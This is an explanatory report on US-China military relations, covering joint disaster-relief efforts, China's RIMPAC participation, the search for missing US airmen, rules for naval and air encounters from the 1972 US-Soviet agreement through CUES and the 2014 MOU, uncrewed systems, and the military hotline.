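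Typhoon Haiyan hit the Philippines on 8 November 2013 and killed more than 6,000 people. The disaster resembled the scenario that the US and Chinese armies had been rehearsing, including that same week. On 14 November, the day of their field exercise at Bellows, the American aircraft carrier *George Washington* arrived off the Philippines to lead a relief operation that eventually involved some 13,000 US personnel. China, which was in a bitter dispute with the Philippines over the South China Sea, first offered $100,000 in government aid. After widespread criticism, it increased the sum and sent its hospital ship, the *Peace Ark*, which arrived on 24 November, when the American operation was already winding down. The two efforts hardly overlapped and were not combined. More practice in coordination could not have helped much, because the Chinese government was slow to decide to take part.

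The search for Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 came closest to a shared operation. The aircraft disappeared on 8 March 2014 with 239 people aboard, most of them Chinese. When the search moved to the southern Indian Ocean, Australia ran it from Perth, where American P-8 patrol aircraft and Chinese Il-76 transports were based. Australian coordinators assigned search areas each day, so the Americans and Chinese followed a single plan that neither country controlled. SHADE had made cooperation easier in the Gulf of Aden in much the same way.

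In Liberia, during the Ebola epidemic that autumn, the two militaries did similar jobs separately. American troops built treatment clinics around the country and trained health workers. Chinese army engineers built a 100-bed treatment centre in Monrovia, the capital, and PLA medics staffed it. Liberia needed beds from any source, so two separate programmes may have served it as well as a joint one.

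After the April 2015 earthquake in Nepal, US Marines flew helicopters to remote villages, while Chinese troops brought their own helicopters and cleared the road to the Tibetan border. Nepal's army ran a coordination centre for the foreign militaries. The US and Chinese militaries had rehearsed this kind of situation in the exchange, with the host country in charge and the two foreign armies doing different jobs. But India, Britain and other countries also sent forces, which fitted into the same arrangement without years of practice with the PLA, so it is difficult to say whether the rehearsals made any difference.

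Civil Beat reports that Chinese peacekeepers and American troops cooperated directly after the Haiti earthquake of January 2010. The Chinese were already there with a United Nations mission. This cooperation did not stop Beijing from breaking off military contacts with Washington that same month.

### RIMPAC

RIMPAC, short for Rim of the Pacific, takes place around Hawaii every two years. In September 2012 Defense Secretary Leon Panetta announced in Beijing that the United States would invite China to the next exercise. The invitation was prestigious because the other participants were mostly American allies and partners.

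China sent four ships, including the *Peace Ark*, and about 1,100 people to the RIMPAC exercise in 2014. *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* records that the PLA took part in the relief drills.

China also sent an uninvited fifth ship, an electronic surveillance vessel built to collect radio and radar signals, which stayed off Hawaii during the exercise. It remained outside US territorial waters but inside the American exclusive economic zone, where the United States controls fishing and seabed resources up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. The United States interprets the law of the sea as allowing foreign warships to gather intelligence in such zones, though China objects when American ships do so off its coast.

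Admiral Samuel Locklear, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, saw some good news in this, saying that by sending the ship China had accepted the American view of what navies may do in these zones. But Beijing called its ship's conduct lawful and continued to object to American surveillance. Representative Randy Forbes, a Republican who followed naval affairs in the House, said that China's first RIMPAC should be its last.

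The episode suggests that joining an exercise reveals only part of what a navy wants to learn. China had ships in the exercise, where its officers saw what the hosts chose to show them, but it still thought it worthwhile to listen from a ship outside. The Americans had presumably expected spying, but they had not expected it from a participant, because none had sent such a ship before.

The US Navy invited China again anyway. In 2016, The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, reported that China was sending five ships and 1,200 people. By then China had built large artificial islands in the South China Sea, and critics in Washington were asking why the United States was rewarding it.

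In May 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to that summer's Rim of the Pacific (RIMPAC) exercise. It said China had placed anti-ship missiles, air-defence missiles and electronic jammers on disputed islands in the South China Sea. Congress then wrote the exclusion into Public Law 115-232. China may not return until it meets several conditions, one of which is a four-year record of "taking actions toward stabilizing the region".

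The invitation had been useful leverage because the Pentagon could offer or withdraw it, but withdrawing it did not get the missiles removed. Once Congress had added a four-year wait, the invitation gave the US very little leverage because no administration could offer China a quick return in exchange for anything. China sent a surveillance ship to watch the 2018 exercise too, and it did not take part in 2020, 2022 or 2024.

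Critics thought excluding China from RIMPAC was right on military grounds, whatever its effect on American leverage. *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* reports that some policymakers worry that even non-combat exercises give the PLA know-how, experience and prestige, and a chance to sharpen skills it would use in a war. The concern about prestige is the strongest for RIMPAC, since a few weeks of relief drills could add little to what the Chinese navy was already learning from its Gulf of Aden patrols.

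### The search for missing American servicemen

The two militaries also cooperate to find the remains of Americans who died in China. Many of the missing were airmen in the Second World War, when the United States supported China against Japan. Some had flown the Hump, the supply route from India over the Himalayas, on which more than 1,000 Chinese and American aircrew died. Military Times' *US recovery teams begin new search in China for remains of MIAs* (2026) puts the number of unresolved cases in China at about 678, including some from the Korean War, the Cold War and the Vietnam War.

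The United States and China have worked together to find missing American service members since the 1970s. In 2008 their defence ministries signed an MOU in Shanghai that set up a formal mechanism for this work, and China agreed to give limited access to PLA records that might help. An American team investigates a site with Chinese specialists and local officials, and if the evidence is good, a recovery team excavates it. Scientists at the Defense POW/MIA Accounting Agency, the Pentagon office responsible for the missing, then test the DNA of any remains and compare them with military records.

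The search for missing American service members in China has been slow, with about ten searches since 2008. One success was the recovery of First Lieutenant Morton Sher, a 22-year-old fighter pilot who crashed at Hengyang, in Hunan province, in August 1943. Villagers put up a makeshift headstone, but a search after the war found nothing, and the US Army classified him as unrecoverable. The Defense POW/MIA Accounting Agency identified his remains in June 2025.

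The agency can use DNA to check whether remains from China belong to a missing airman, so China would gain little by handing over the wrong ones. It has no comparable way to check the archives, so it may never learn that a file exists if the PLA holds it back.

At a handover in Chengdu in November 2026, US Navy Commander Gregory Pavone called the search for missing US airmen "one of the most durable areas of cooperation between our two militaries", according to Global Times' *China's search for US airmen lost along Hump Route* (2026). KBS World's *USA und China kooperieren wieder für Bergung von Überresten von US-Kriegsgefallenen* reported, however, that the work stopped in 2019 because of the pandemic. It remained suspended after China relaxed its pandemic rules, because Beijing had cut off military dialogue. Xi proposed restarting it when he met Biden in San Francisco in November 2023,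 and an American team was looking for three missing men by January 2024.

The September 2026 summit therefore changed little. In Xinhua's wording, the two militaries agreed to "continue" the search, and American teams had already spent much of that summer in Hunan and Guangxi. A Chinese civilian team attached to a private museum recovered the remains that China handed over in November, eight bone fragments from a glacier more than 5,000 metres up in Tibet. The team needed three expeditions, and the first failed because a cable crossing over a river was damaged.

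The more immediate threat now comes from Washington. Military Times reports that the agency's budget fell from $185 million in fiscal year 2025 to $167 million in 2026, with $160 million projected for 2027. The agency's director told families that the number of its teams in Vietnam would fall from 27 to seven. Congress is considering an extra $40 million.

The search brings China good publicity while requiring little of it. The summit outcomes also mentioned that the two countries had been allies in the Second World War, and an official of China's Central Military Commission said at the handover that the search could help build a better relationship. The families get an answer, which matters a great deal to them whether or not relations improve.

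### Whether easy cooperation spreads

In 2016 General Robert Brown, who then led U.S. Army Pacific, made the most ambitious claim for the disaster exchange. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command reported him as saying that when the two sides solve problems together and strengthen their partnership, "we assure peace, prosperity and security". Few people would defend those exact words, but the weaker claim that habits and acquaintances formed on easy subjects carry over to harder ones is common and deserves a test.

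Several kinds of evidence would support the idea that cooperation on disaster relief helps the two militaries manage harder security issues. Officers who had met at a disaster relief exchange might later use those contacts to settle a dangerous incident. Forces that had trained together might behave more safely around each other than forces that had not. The same people might move the agenda in steps from rescue to more sensitive subjects. Or contacts on hard subjects might be more likely to last through bad years because the easy ones had continued.

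The strongest evidence that easy cooperation, such as joint exercises, encourages harder cooperation on security rules comes from 2014 and 2015. *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* shows that military contacts peaked at 41 in 2014. China first took part in the RIMPAC naval exercise that year, and in November the two defence ministries signed MOUs on encounters at sea and on notifying each other of major military activities. Easy and hard cooperation grew together, but the presidents of both countries wanted better military ties at the time, which would have produced more of each even if neither had influenced the other.

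The years from 2018 are a better test of the two explanations, because political relations worsened while the disaster exchange continued. If relief work had protected the harder subjects, there should be some sign of it in those years. Reported contacts never exceeded twenty a year during the first Trump administration. The Pentagon counted at least nine unsafe incidents between American and Chinese aircraft over the South China Sea from March to May 2020. That November, senior officers of both armies closed the online disaster exchange with compliments. The annual meeting on maritime safety, due in December, did not take place on schedule, and each side blamed the other.

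The senior Chinese officer at that closing session, Lieutenant General Lin Xiangyang, spoke of the "precious experiences" the armies had gained. At the time he commanded the ground forces of the Eastern Theater, which faces Taiwan. By August 2022 he commanded the whole theater, which held the large exercises around Taiwan after Pelosi's visit. He was carrying out orders on both occasions, which is the difficulty with the claim. Officers may form habits at an exchange, but in China the political leadership decides whether to harass an aircraft, cancel a meeting or surround an island with warships, or sets the policy those decisions follow.

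Defenders of the contacts argue that relations might have been worse without the exchange, but the same could be said of any programme, however useless. A better argument is that the exchange was tiny and involved the wrong people. It included dozens of soldiers a year, while the dangerous encounters are between ships and aircraft, whose crews took almost no part. This is a fair defence of relief work against the charge that it failed, but defenders who use it must give up the claim that this exchange could have made the South China Sea safer.

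*U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* reports that advocates of engagement think even stagnant dialogues offer some predictability, which matters more as the wider relationship deteriorates. On that view, an annual meeting is useful because it happens regularly, whether or not it builds habits. The disaster exchange was held annually until 2020 and then stopped.

Part of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what the contacts are for. According to Roll Call's *U.S. China Mil-to-Mil Ties Set to Reach Historic High* (2015), American officials treated them as a path to understanding, while Beijing treated them more as a signal, starting and stopping them as diplomatic relations changed. If Beijing sees them that way, it will expand relief work when it wants to show that relations are good and let it lapse when it does not, so politics will drive relief work rather than the reverse.

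The resumption in 2024 fits this. Americans searching for remains were back in China in January, and that same month the two ministries resumed their annual defence policy talks, which Beijing had cancelled in 2022. Both followed from the two presidents' agreement in San Francisco, and the policy talks did not depend on the search resuming first.

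## Rules for encounters between ships and aircraft

The most dangerous encounters between the two militaries happen off China's coast, where American warships and surveillance aircraft operate and Chinese crews come out to watch or block them. These encounters are becoming more common. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023) notes that navies are holding more exercises, that they increasingly rehearse fighting one another, and that rivals send ships to watch. The two governments' rules for such encounters draw heavily on a 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies.

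### The Soviet precedent

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships trailed each other across the oceans, and crews on both sides tried to scare each other off. In May 1967 Soviet warships scraped against the destroyer USS *Walker* in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. Washington proposed talks in 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. The negotiators needed only two sessions of nine days each. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this speed to the naval staffs who ran the talks and kept them practical and away from political attention. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

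Soviet ships followed American aircraft carriers and American aircraft flew low over Soviet ships, so a captain on either side could lose sailors to someone else's reckless maneuver. The two navies could keep watching each other, but they had to do it more carefully.

The agreement applies beyond territorial waters. Captains may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships and aircraft, fire flares at them, or shine searchlights onto a ship's bridge. Ships must not interfere with the other side's formations. A ship on surveillance must stay far enough away to avoid "embarrassing or endangering" the ship it is watching, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. Pilots may not practise attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them.

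The two navies also adopted a short code that lets crews communicate without improvising in a foreign language. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008) sets it out for American crews. Each signal consists of two letters and a digit, sometimes followed by a number for a distance, a course or a time. "RT9 – 6" means that a ship will cross behind the other at 600 metres. If an American ship is about to practise gunnery to its east while a Russian aircraft is nearby, its radio operator sends "UY3 – 2". "UY3" announces the firing and asks the aircraft to keep clear, and "2" means the danger is to the east. The pilot replies "ZL1", meaning received and understood.

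The agreement set no minimum distance. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*, the negotiators settled for general rules of conduct and a promise that they could return to the question. A captain could therefore always argue that a close pass had been safe, and much depended on what the two navies did after an incident.

American ships report a suspected violation immediately and send a full account within 15 working days, including a timeline, a reconstruction on a chart and, if possible, video. The Navy wants the video to show part of the American ship in the foreground, for perspective, and preferably the other ship's wake, which shows how it has been turning. Naval headquarters can raise the case with the Russian naval attaché soon afterwards, but under the U.S. Navy's instruction this is not a diplomatic protest. Officers of the two navies then discuss the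 detailed reports in person at a yearly review.

*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the IncSea review came close to lapsing in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Americans complained of six violations in one week of April, and two more incidents later that month, against USS *Harlan County*, a landing ship they had sent to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the Soviets might then claim a breach of the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain. The delegation went but declined the usual lavish outings, and its Soviet hosts kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

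In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman told reporters that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, the harassment stopped. He said the US Navy had also changed how its fighters joined up on Soviet bombers. Lehman had an interest in praising the arrangement, but his admission about American pilots makes the praise more believable.

In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The Americans were exercising what they considered a right of passage through waters that Moscow claimed as territorial, so the 1972 agreement did not apply. The two governments solved that problem in September 1989 by publishing a shared interpretation of the law on passage. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by Thomas Shugart of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concludes that the 1972 agreement reduced the number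 and severity of collisions and near-collisions but did not end them. Other governments evidently thought such an agreement worth having, since twelve NATO members, including the United States, signed one with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

### Talks without rules, 1998 to 2013

China and the United States adopted only this model's meetings. Their 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) provided for talks but did not list forbidden acts or establish signals.

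Many American officers thought the existing collision regulations were enough. *U.S.-China Incidents at Sea* (Pedrozo 2012) quotes a head of the US Navy's reply when the Financial Times asked him about the need for an incidents-at-sea agreement with China: "We have one. It is called the rules of the road." He meant COLREGS, the international convention on preventing collisions, which binds every ship on the high seas, including warships. But those regulations assume that both captains want to avoid each other. The US Navy's instruction on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement states that they do not fully account for surveillance, and that no internationally recognized rules cover encounters between ships and aircraft or between two aircraft.

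On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter intercepting an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with it near the southern Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The 24 American crew members made an emergency landing on Hainan, and China held them for eleven days. Each government blamed the other's pilot. The MMCA was three years old, but it didn't specify how a fighter should approach another aircraft, so the two sides had no agreed standard for judging the two accounts.

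In 2009, five Chinese vessels harassed USNS *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship, more than 75 nautical miles off Hainan. Only one belonged to the Chinese navy; two were law enforcement ships and two were fishing boats (Zlomek, *The Siren's Song of Coast Guard Behavioral Norms in the Western Pacific*, 2021). After the incident, FAS's *Incidents at Sea* (2009) described the 1998 US-China agreement as evidently inadequate and expressed hope for one like the 1972 US-Soviet agreement.

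The encounter that did most to change minds took place in December 2013, when the cruiser USS *Cowpens* was observing China's aircraft carrier, the *Liaoning*, in the South China Sea. A Chinese navy ship cut across the cruiser's path, and the *Cowpens* veered away with about 100 yards to spare, according to Stars and Stripes' *Agreement signed on guidelines for unplanned maritime encounters* (2014). Chinese state media accused the *Cowpens* of deliberate provocation, the shipping news site Marine Link reported. The collision regulations plainly applied, and the two captains eventually talked by radio, but they had no agreed rules for how a ship following a carrier should behave or how the carrier's escorts may warn it off. In 1972 the Americans and Soviets had accepted duties for both the watching ship and the ships being watched.

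### The 2014 code and memorandum, and the 2015 annex

On 22 April 2014 the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a forum of 21 navies that includes the American and Chinese ones, adopted the *Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea* (CUES) in Qingdao. China had objected to it in the previous two years and agreed after the members rewrote many provisions. The code is voluntary and not legally binding.

Under the code, captains should keep a safe distance at all times but, as in 1972, there is no set figure. They have to weigh visibility, traffic, wind, current, both ships' manoeuvrability, engine reliability, crew training, and how well they understand the other ship's intentions. A lone ship should stay out of the way of a formation and not try to pass through it, although this does not give the formation right of way. Ships should not manoeuvre in ways that hinder each other's passage.

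The code then lists actions "the prudent commander might generally avoid", including aiming guns, missiles, torpedo tubes or fire-control radar at another ship or aircraft, firing rockets or other objects towards it, lighting up its bridge or cockpit, using lasers that could injure people or damage equipment, and performing aerobatics or mock attacks near a ship. Fire-control radar is included because crews use it to aim just before shooting, and the targeted crew cannot tell a gesture from an attack. The wording is mild for such actions, most of which the 1972 agreement banned outright.

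Ships make first radio contact on VHF channel 16, in English unless both sides agree otherwise. The caller names the ship it is calling, says "this is" and its own call sign, gives the message, and ends with "over" or "out". A caller that cannot identify the other ship says "unknown station" and gives that ship's position, course and speed, so that the ship knows it is being called.

The bilateral rules followed in November 2014. That August, a Chinese fighter had flown within nine metres of an American patrol aircraft, according to The Japan Times' *Despite agreements, risks linger of U.S.-China naval mishaps* (2015). Beijing replied that its pilot had kept a safe distance. *When Eagle Meets Dragon* describes the eight weeks of negotiations that followed, including five week-long meetings between the two militaries. They produced the two MOUs, one on encounters and one on notifying each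 other of major military activities.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior for Safety* (2014) draws mostly on existing texts, including the collision regulations, the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and CUES. It requires military vessels to keep a safe distance from each other. It does not prejudice either side's view of military activity in exclusive economic zones, where the two countries disagree about American surveillance. They settle differences over the rules through confidential consultations. The Congressional Research Service's *President Obama's November 2014 Visit to China* noted that the MOU was not binding, and the first version had rules only for ships, although its full title also covers air encounters.

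Zhou (2015), in *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done*, welcomed the US-China memorandum on air and maritime encounters both as the first confidence-building measures between the two militaries and for putting them on an equal footing, although China's was much weaker. China therefore gained status from the agreement, and the United States mostly gained safety. The Diplomat's *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) called it a step forward but predicted more incidents, because the two countries still disagreed about what American forces may do near China.

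The two sides signed rules for aircraft in September 2015, as a supplement to the U.S. Department of Defense's MOU. Pilots must fly professionally when they approach another aircraft and keep a safe separation, though again no distance is specified. They should make radio contact when necessary, avoid reckless manoeuvres and refrain from "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures". The Himalayan Times' *China, US stress good manners in avoiding aerial incidents* noted that there was no evidence of insults playing a part in recent encounters. Southeast Asian defence ministers used very similar wording in 2018, in guidelines that Singapore's Ministry of Defence publishes.

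### Two warships on a closing course

Suppose an American destroyer is steering due east at 15 knots in the South China Sea, far from any reef. Its radar shows a Chinese frigate 8.5 nautical miles to the south-east, steering due north at the same speed. If neither ship changes course or speed, they will collide in 24 minutes. Officers on both ships can tell without a computer that they are on a collision course, because the other ship's compass bearing stays the same as the distance shrinks.

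Under the collision regulations, when two ships cross, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side gives way, which in this case is the American destroyer. Its captain should turn early, and sharply enough for the Chinese officers to notice. The Chinese frigate's captain should hold course and speed so that the Americans can predict where the frigate will be. If the destroyer turns 45 degrees to starboard when the ships are five miles apart, it will pass behind the frigate and come no closer than about 1.9 miles.

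The two ships should be in radio contact by then. An officer on the American destroyer calls the Chinese frigate on channel 16, using its hull number if it is visible, and a Chinese officer answers with the frigate's call sign and nationality. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) lets each captain decide whether to share the ship's position and intentions, for example that the destroyer will turn to starboard and pass astern. As the destroyer turns, it gives one short blast on its whistle, the standard signal for a turn to starboard. Neither crew points a weapon or switches on fire-control radar.

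If the frigate instead turns to port and stops across the destroyer's path, its captain has failed to hold course and has ignored CUES' advice against hindering another ship's passage. The American captain can sound five short blasts to signal doubt that the frigate is doing enough to avoid a collision, but must still stop or swerve, because nothing in the regulations entitles a captain to hit another ship. During the encounter, the rules therefore can't stop a reckless captain from forcing a careful one to give way.

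Any remedy comes at a meeting. The destroyer's crew saves its radar tracks, radio recordings and video, and American officials can complain through defence or diplomatic channels. The MMCA usually has two rounds of talks a year, so the incident may wait several months for a working group or the annual meeting, where officers from both sides go over the encounters since the last review. The Americans can show their evidence, ask for an explanation and ask for the practice to stop, as Lehman's delegations did with the Soviets. The Chinese can answer with their own recordings or say that the destroyer should not have been there. Nobody rules on fault, and the naval symposium does not arbitrate disputes under its code either. The talks are confidential, so outsiders cannot learn what either side conceded, and the Americans may never find out whether the frigate's captain was reprimanded or rewarded.

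### How well the two sides have kept the rules

The agreements worked well at first. In February 2015 USS *Fort Worth* and the Chinese frigate *Hengshui* practised the code together at sea (Dempsey, 2015, *USS Fort Worth Conducts Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea*). That autumn, Marine Link reported, American military officials credited the agreements with helping to prevent any repeat of incidents as serious as those of 2013 and 2014. But in September 2015 the crew of an American RC-135 surveillance aircraft reported an unsafe pass by a Chinese jet. The Diplomat's *No More Dangerous Intercepts for US, China Military Aircraft?* (2015) notes that the Pentagon declined to call the pass unsafe and saw no sign of a near-collision. The rules set no fixed distance, so even officers on the same side could disagree about whether a pilot had broken them.

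The record at sea then got worse. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of USS *Decatur* near a Chinese-held reef in the South China Sea, and in June 2023 a Chinese warship crossed about 150 yards ahead of USS *Chung-Hoon* in the Taiwan Strait. Shugart considers such close approaches violations of the collision regulations and says the MOU should have prevented them.

In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had documented more than 180 coercive and risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft since autumn 2021, more than in the entire preceding decade. It released photographs and videos of some of them. In one case, an American radioed a Chinese fighter that had come too close, and its pilot replied with an expletive, despite the rules' clause on uncivil language.

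One side made that count and decided which intercepts were risky. Without a figure for all intercepts, including the uneventful ones, it is hard to tell whether Chinese pilots had become more reckless or had just met more American aircraft. But the increase from the previous decade is so large that more flights are unlikely to explain all of it.

Beijing replied that American aircraft and ships come to China's doorstep to spy, and that this is the root of the danger. Later that month its defence ministry published its own footage of an American destroyer that it accused of harassing Chinese warships. The 2015 annex asks for the same care whatever the other aircraft's mission, so spying does not excuse dangerous flying. But China's objection to the spying explains why it has less reason to keep the rules than the Soviet Union had. The Soviet and American navies both wanted to keep watching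 each other safely. China wants the American flights to stop, and if every intercept were polite and predictable, Washington could continue them indefinitely at little risk.

American commanders reported early in 2024 that risky intercepts had fallen sharply since Xi and Biden met in November 2023. The meeting did not change the rules, and the MMCA talks, which Beijing had suspended in August 2022, cannot explain the improvement because they did not resume until April 2024. It seems that Chinese pilots could fly safely all along and did so when their superiors wanted them to. The annex therefore does not appear to have restrained them by itself, but it may have helped by giving their superiors a clear standard to order them back to.

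The sharpest difference from the Soviet case is that Beijing cancelled the MMCA meetings in 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In 1980 the United States still sent its delegation to Moscow, despite its anger over the invasion of Afghanistan and violations of the agreement. After Beijing's cancellation, the encounter rules stayed formally in force, but for twenty months the two sides had no meetings at which to review them. That gap covered much of the period in which the Pentagon was counting dangerous intercepts.

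The talks have been regular since then. After the April 2024 meeting, the two sides met in Qingdao that November. According to Sim's *China, US militaries hold fresh talks to manage risks*, the American team included officers from Indo-Pacific Command, the Pacific Fleet and Pacific Air Forces, and China sent its navy and air force. In 2026 a working group met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May to review encounters since the 2025 meeting. The annual meeting in Shanghai that November coincided with a meeting between Xi and Trump in Shenzhen. According to Global Times, the PLA Navy presented the talks as a way of carrying out what the two leaders had agreed. This suggests that another quarrel between the leaders could still disrupt the talks.

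### Coastguards, militia and disputed waters

CUES covers naval ships and aircraft, but Ton (2017) points out in *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations* that most incidents in the East and South China Seas involve civilian law enforcement ships and aircraft, and that the code's geographical scope is unclear.

China's coastguard is the largest in the world. By 2021 it had about 130 ships of more than 1,000 tons, and the two biggest, at over 10,000 tons each, were larger than an American destroyer. In 2015 China said the existing rules did not apply to its coastguard. The two presidents promised a separate arrangement for coastguards that year, but it had still not appeared six years later.

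Zlomek, a captain in the US Coast Guard, thinks that no new text is needed to cover China's coastguard. The 2014 MOU applies to "military vessels", a category that includes auxiliaries under the exclusive control of the armed forces. In 2018 China moved its coastguard under the Central Military Commission, which also commands the PLA, so its ships now fit the definition. The US Coast Guard already follows the rules voluntarily in the region. Zlomek suspects that Beijing may prefer its coastguard to be unpredictable, since its job includes pushing rivals out of disputed waters, in which case better drafting will not help.

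The maritime militia, made up largely of fishing crews who also work for the state, is even harder to bring under the rules. Official Chinese documents list the militia as part of China's armed forces, which might make a boat on militia duty a military auxiliary. But unlike a warship, it looks like an ordinary fishing boat, and Beijing can say that it is only fishing. To show otherwise, the United States would have to prove that the crew was following state orders.

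Disputed waters cause a different problem. Near a reef that China claims, a Chinese captain may believe that the American ship has no right to be there and may see blocking it as law enforcement. Marine Link quoted a Pentagon spokesman, Captain Jeff Davis, as insisting that CUES applies "regardless of any territorial claims". *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts* (Rajagopalan, 2014) reports that officers at the 2014 symposium described CUES as no more than a "rules of the road" manual that was not meant to resolve territorial disputes. These statements are compatible, but they give a captain no guidance when the other ship radios an order to leave. The Americans and Soviets solved much the same problem in the Black Sea by agreeing on the law, but Beijing and Washington are nowhere near doing that.

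### Ships and aircraft without crews

CUES counts uncrewed aircraft as naval aircraft, but its definition of a naval ship, which covers warships, auxiliaries and submarines, does not mention vessels without crews. Under the law of the sea, a warship must have a commanding officer and a crew under military discipline, so a drone boat may not qualify. It might still count as an auxiliary, which CUES defines as any other vessel that a state's armed forces own and use for non-commercial government service. American policy is that uncrewed ships have rights of navigation. Kraska's *2022년 해군 작전법에 관한 지휘관 지침서와 무인자율주행함* cites the US Navy's 2022 handbook on the law of naval operations for this position.

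In December 2016, a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater glider, a small research drone, off the Philippines while the ship that had launched it was nearby. The Americans demanded it back by radio. China called it an unidentified device that might endanger shipping and returned it five days later. China would have been very unlikely to seize a vessel with a crew aboard in this way.

Shugart's CNAS report concludes that uncrewed surface ships need new or amended rules, and that existing rules for aircraft need updating for those that fly themselves. It recommends that the United States first declare its own rules for uncrewed systems, together with allies that have adopted CUES, then negotiate small amendments with China through existing channels such as the MMCA, and finally seek a fuller agreement. Under that agreement, the two sides would set aside radio frequencies on which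 crewed ships and aircraft could reach uncrewed ones, and would avoid blinding the sensors that drones use to navigate and avoid collisions. They would also operate uncrewed aircraft to minimize hazards to others, and put no nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft or submarines. The report also suggests signals to show when an operator has lost control of a drone, and zones that armed drones would not enter.

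Shugart tried to choose commitments that the other side could check. The crew of a patrol aircraft can see a drone's position, movement, lights and markings, and sometimes whether it carries weapons. They cannot tell whether a person or a computer is steering it, or what its software will do if another ship comes too close. A rule about behaviour is therefore much easier to check than a rule about autonomy. The ban on nuclear weapons is the weakest item on the list because, as Shugart himself says, an observer could not readily verify whether they are present.

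The fuller agreement would also let either side exempt its uncrewed systems from everything except the nuclear clause, at any time and for as long as it liked. This might make the agreement easier to sign, but a government would be most likely to use the exemption in a crisis. Shugart, who tried the proposals in a tabletop exercise, accepts that they may be of limited value in those conditions. Shooting down a drone can show resolve without killing anyone, and both governments may want to keep that option.

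The existing rules also depend on a captain's judgement. CUES calls for good seamanship and a safe distance, and an experienced officer knows roughly what those mean. Programmers have to turn them into numbers for a computer, so the rules may need some form of the minimum distances that negotiators left out in 1972, at least for uncrewed ships. If each navy picks its own numbers and keeps them secret, two drones could follow their instructions perfectly and still collide.

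The official account of the November 2026 meeting in Shanghai does not mention uncrewed systems. The delegations agreed on topics for the 2027 working group but did not make them public.

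## Hotlines and crisis talks between the two militaries

If a collision happens despite the encounter rules, officials in Washington and Beijing need to learn quickly whether the other side meant it and what it will do next. Their main military channel for this is the Defense Telephone Link, an encrypted line between the Pentagon and China's defence ministry.

Washington spent years asking for a direct telephone line between the two militaries. The two presidents already had a telephone link, agreed on in 1997. In 2005 an American defence official told AFP that the Chinese had set aside the idea of a direct, permanently manned military line, according to DefenceTalk's *US presses China to install military-to-military crisis hotline* (2005). President George W. Bush raised the subject with Hu Jintao in September 2007, and the Pentagon announced a deal on 29 February 2008, according to Patterson's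 *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*. Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first call that April. *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (Baker, 2008) reports that he spoke briefly to the Chinese defence minister and congratulated him on his promotion.

### How a call is made

The US and Chinese defense ministries set out the procedure for calls in 2015, in an annex to their MOU on notifying each other of major military activities. To request a call, a designated office sends the other side a written proposal with the names and titles of both officials, the reason for the call, a date and time, a fallback time, and whether the call will use voice, video or an ordinary unencrypted line. The requesting side should give 48 hours' notice, and the other side should accept or decline in writing within 24 hours. If the two officials cannot find a time, either side may offer a deputy.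 The USC US-China Institute publishes the text of the annex.

Under the annex, a side proposing a call should give 48 hours' notice, and the other side should reply within 24 hours. In a crisis the caller may waive the notice, but the annex sets no shorter deadline for the reply. A reply that meets the deadline could still come too late to affect a fast-moving incident. In 2001, the damaged American EP-3 landed on Hainan within about half an hour after a Chinese fighter hit it.

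Two ministers can talk sooner if both want to. But the procedure is voluntary, and a side that declines a call in writing within a day has fully complied with the annex. American officials can easily tell whether Beijing answered, but they cannot call a refusal a violation.

The people on the link may also be unable to settle much. Admiral Samuel Locklear, the American commander in the Pacific, complained that he could not "pick up a phone and talk directly" to a Chinese admiral or general in a crisis, according to SpaceWar. The Chinese defence minister, who takes the Pentagon chief's calls, is mainly a military diplomat. Dong Jun, the minister in 2024, did not sit on the Central Military Commission, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* pointed out, so he had no real power to decide anything.

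### The record in crises

China was reluctant to talk even before the link existed. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed its embassy in Belgrade, Jiang Zemin refused to take President Bill Clinton's call for several days. After the 2001 collision, the presidents did not use their line. Accounts differ on how long China took to respond that day. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, say that its foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. The Pacific Forum's *Another “hotline” with China isn’t the answer* gives the delay as 24 hours and quotes John Keefe, who worked at the American embassy, calling it "the day of phone calls not returned".

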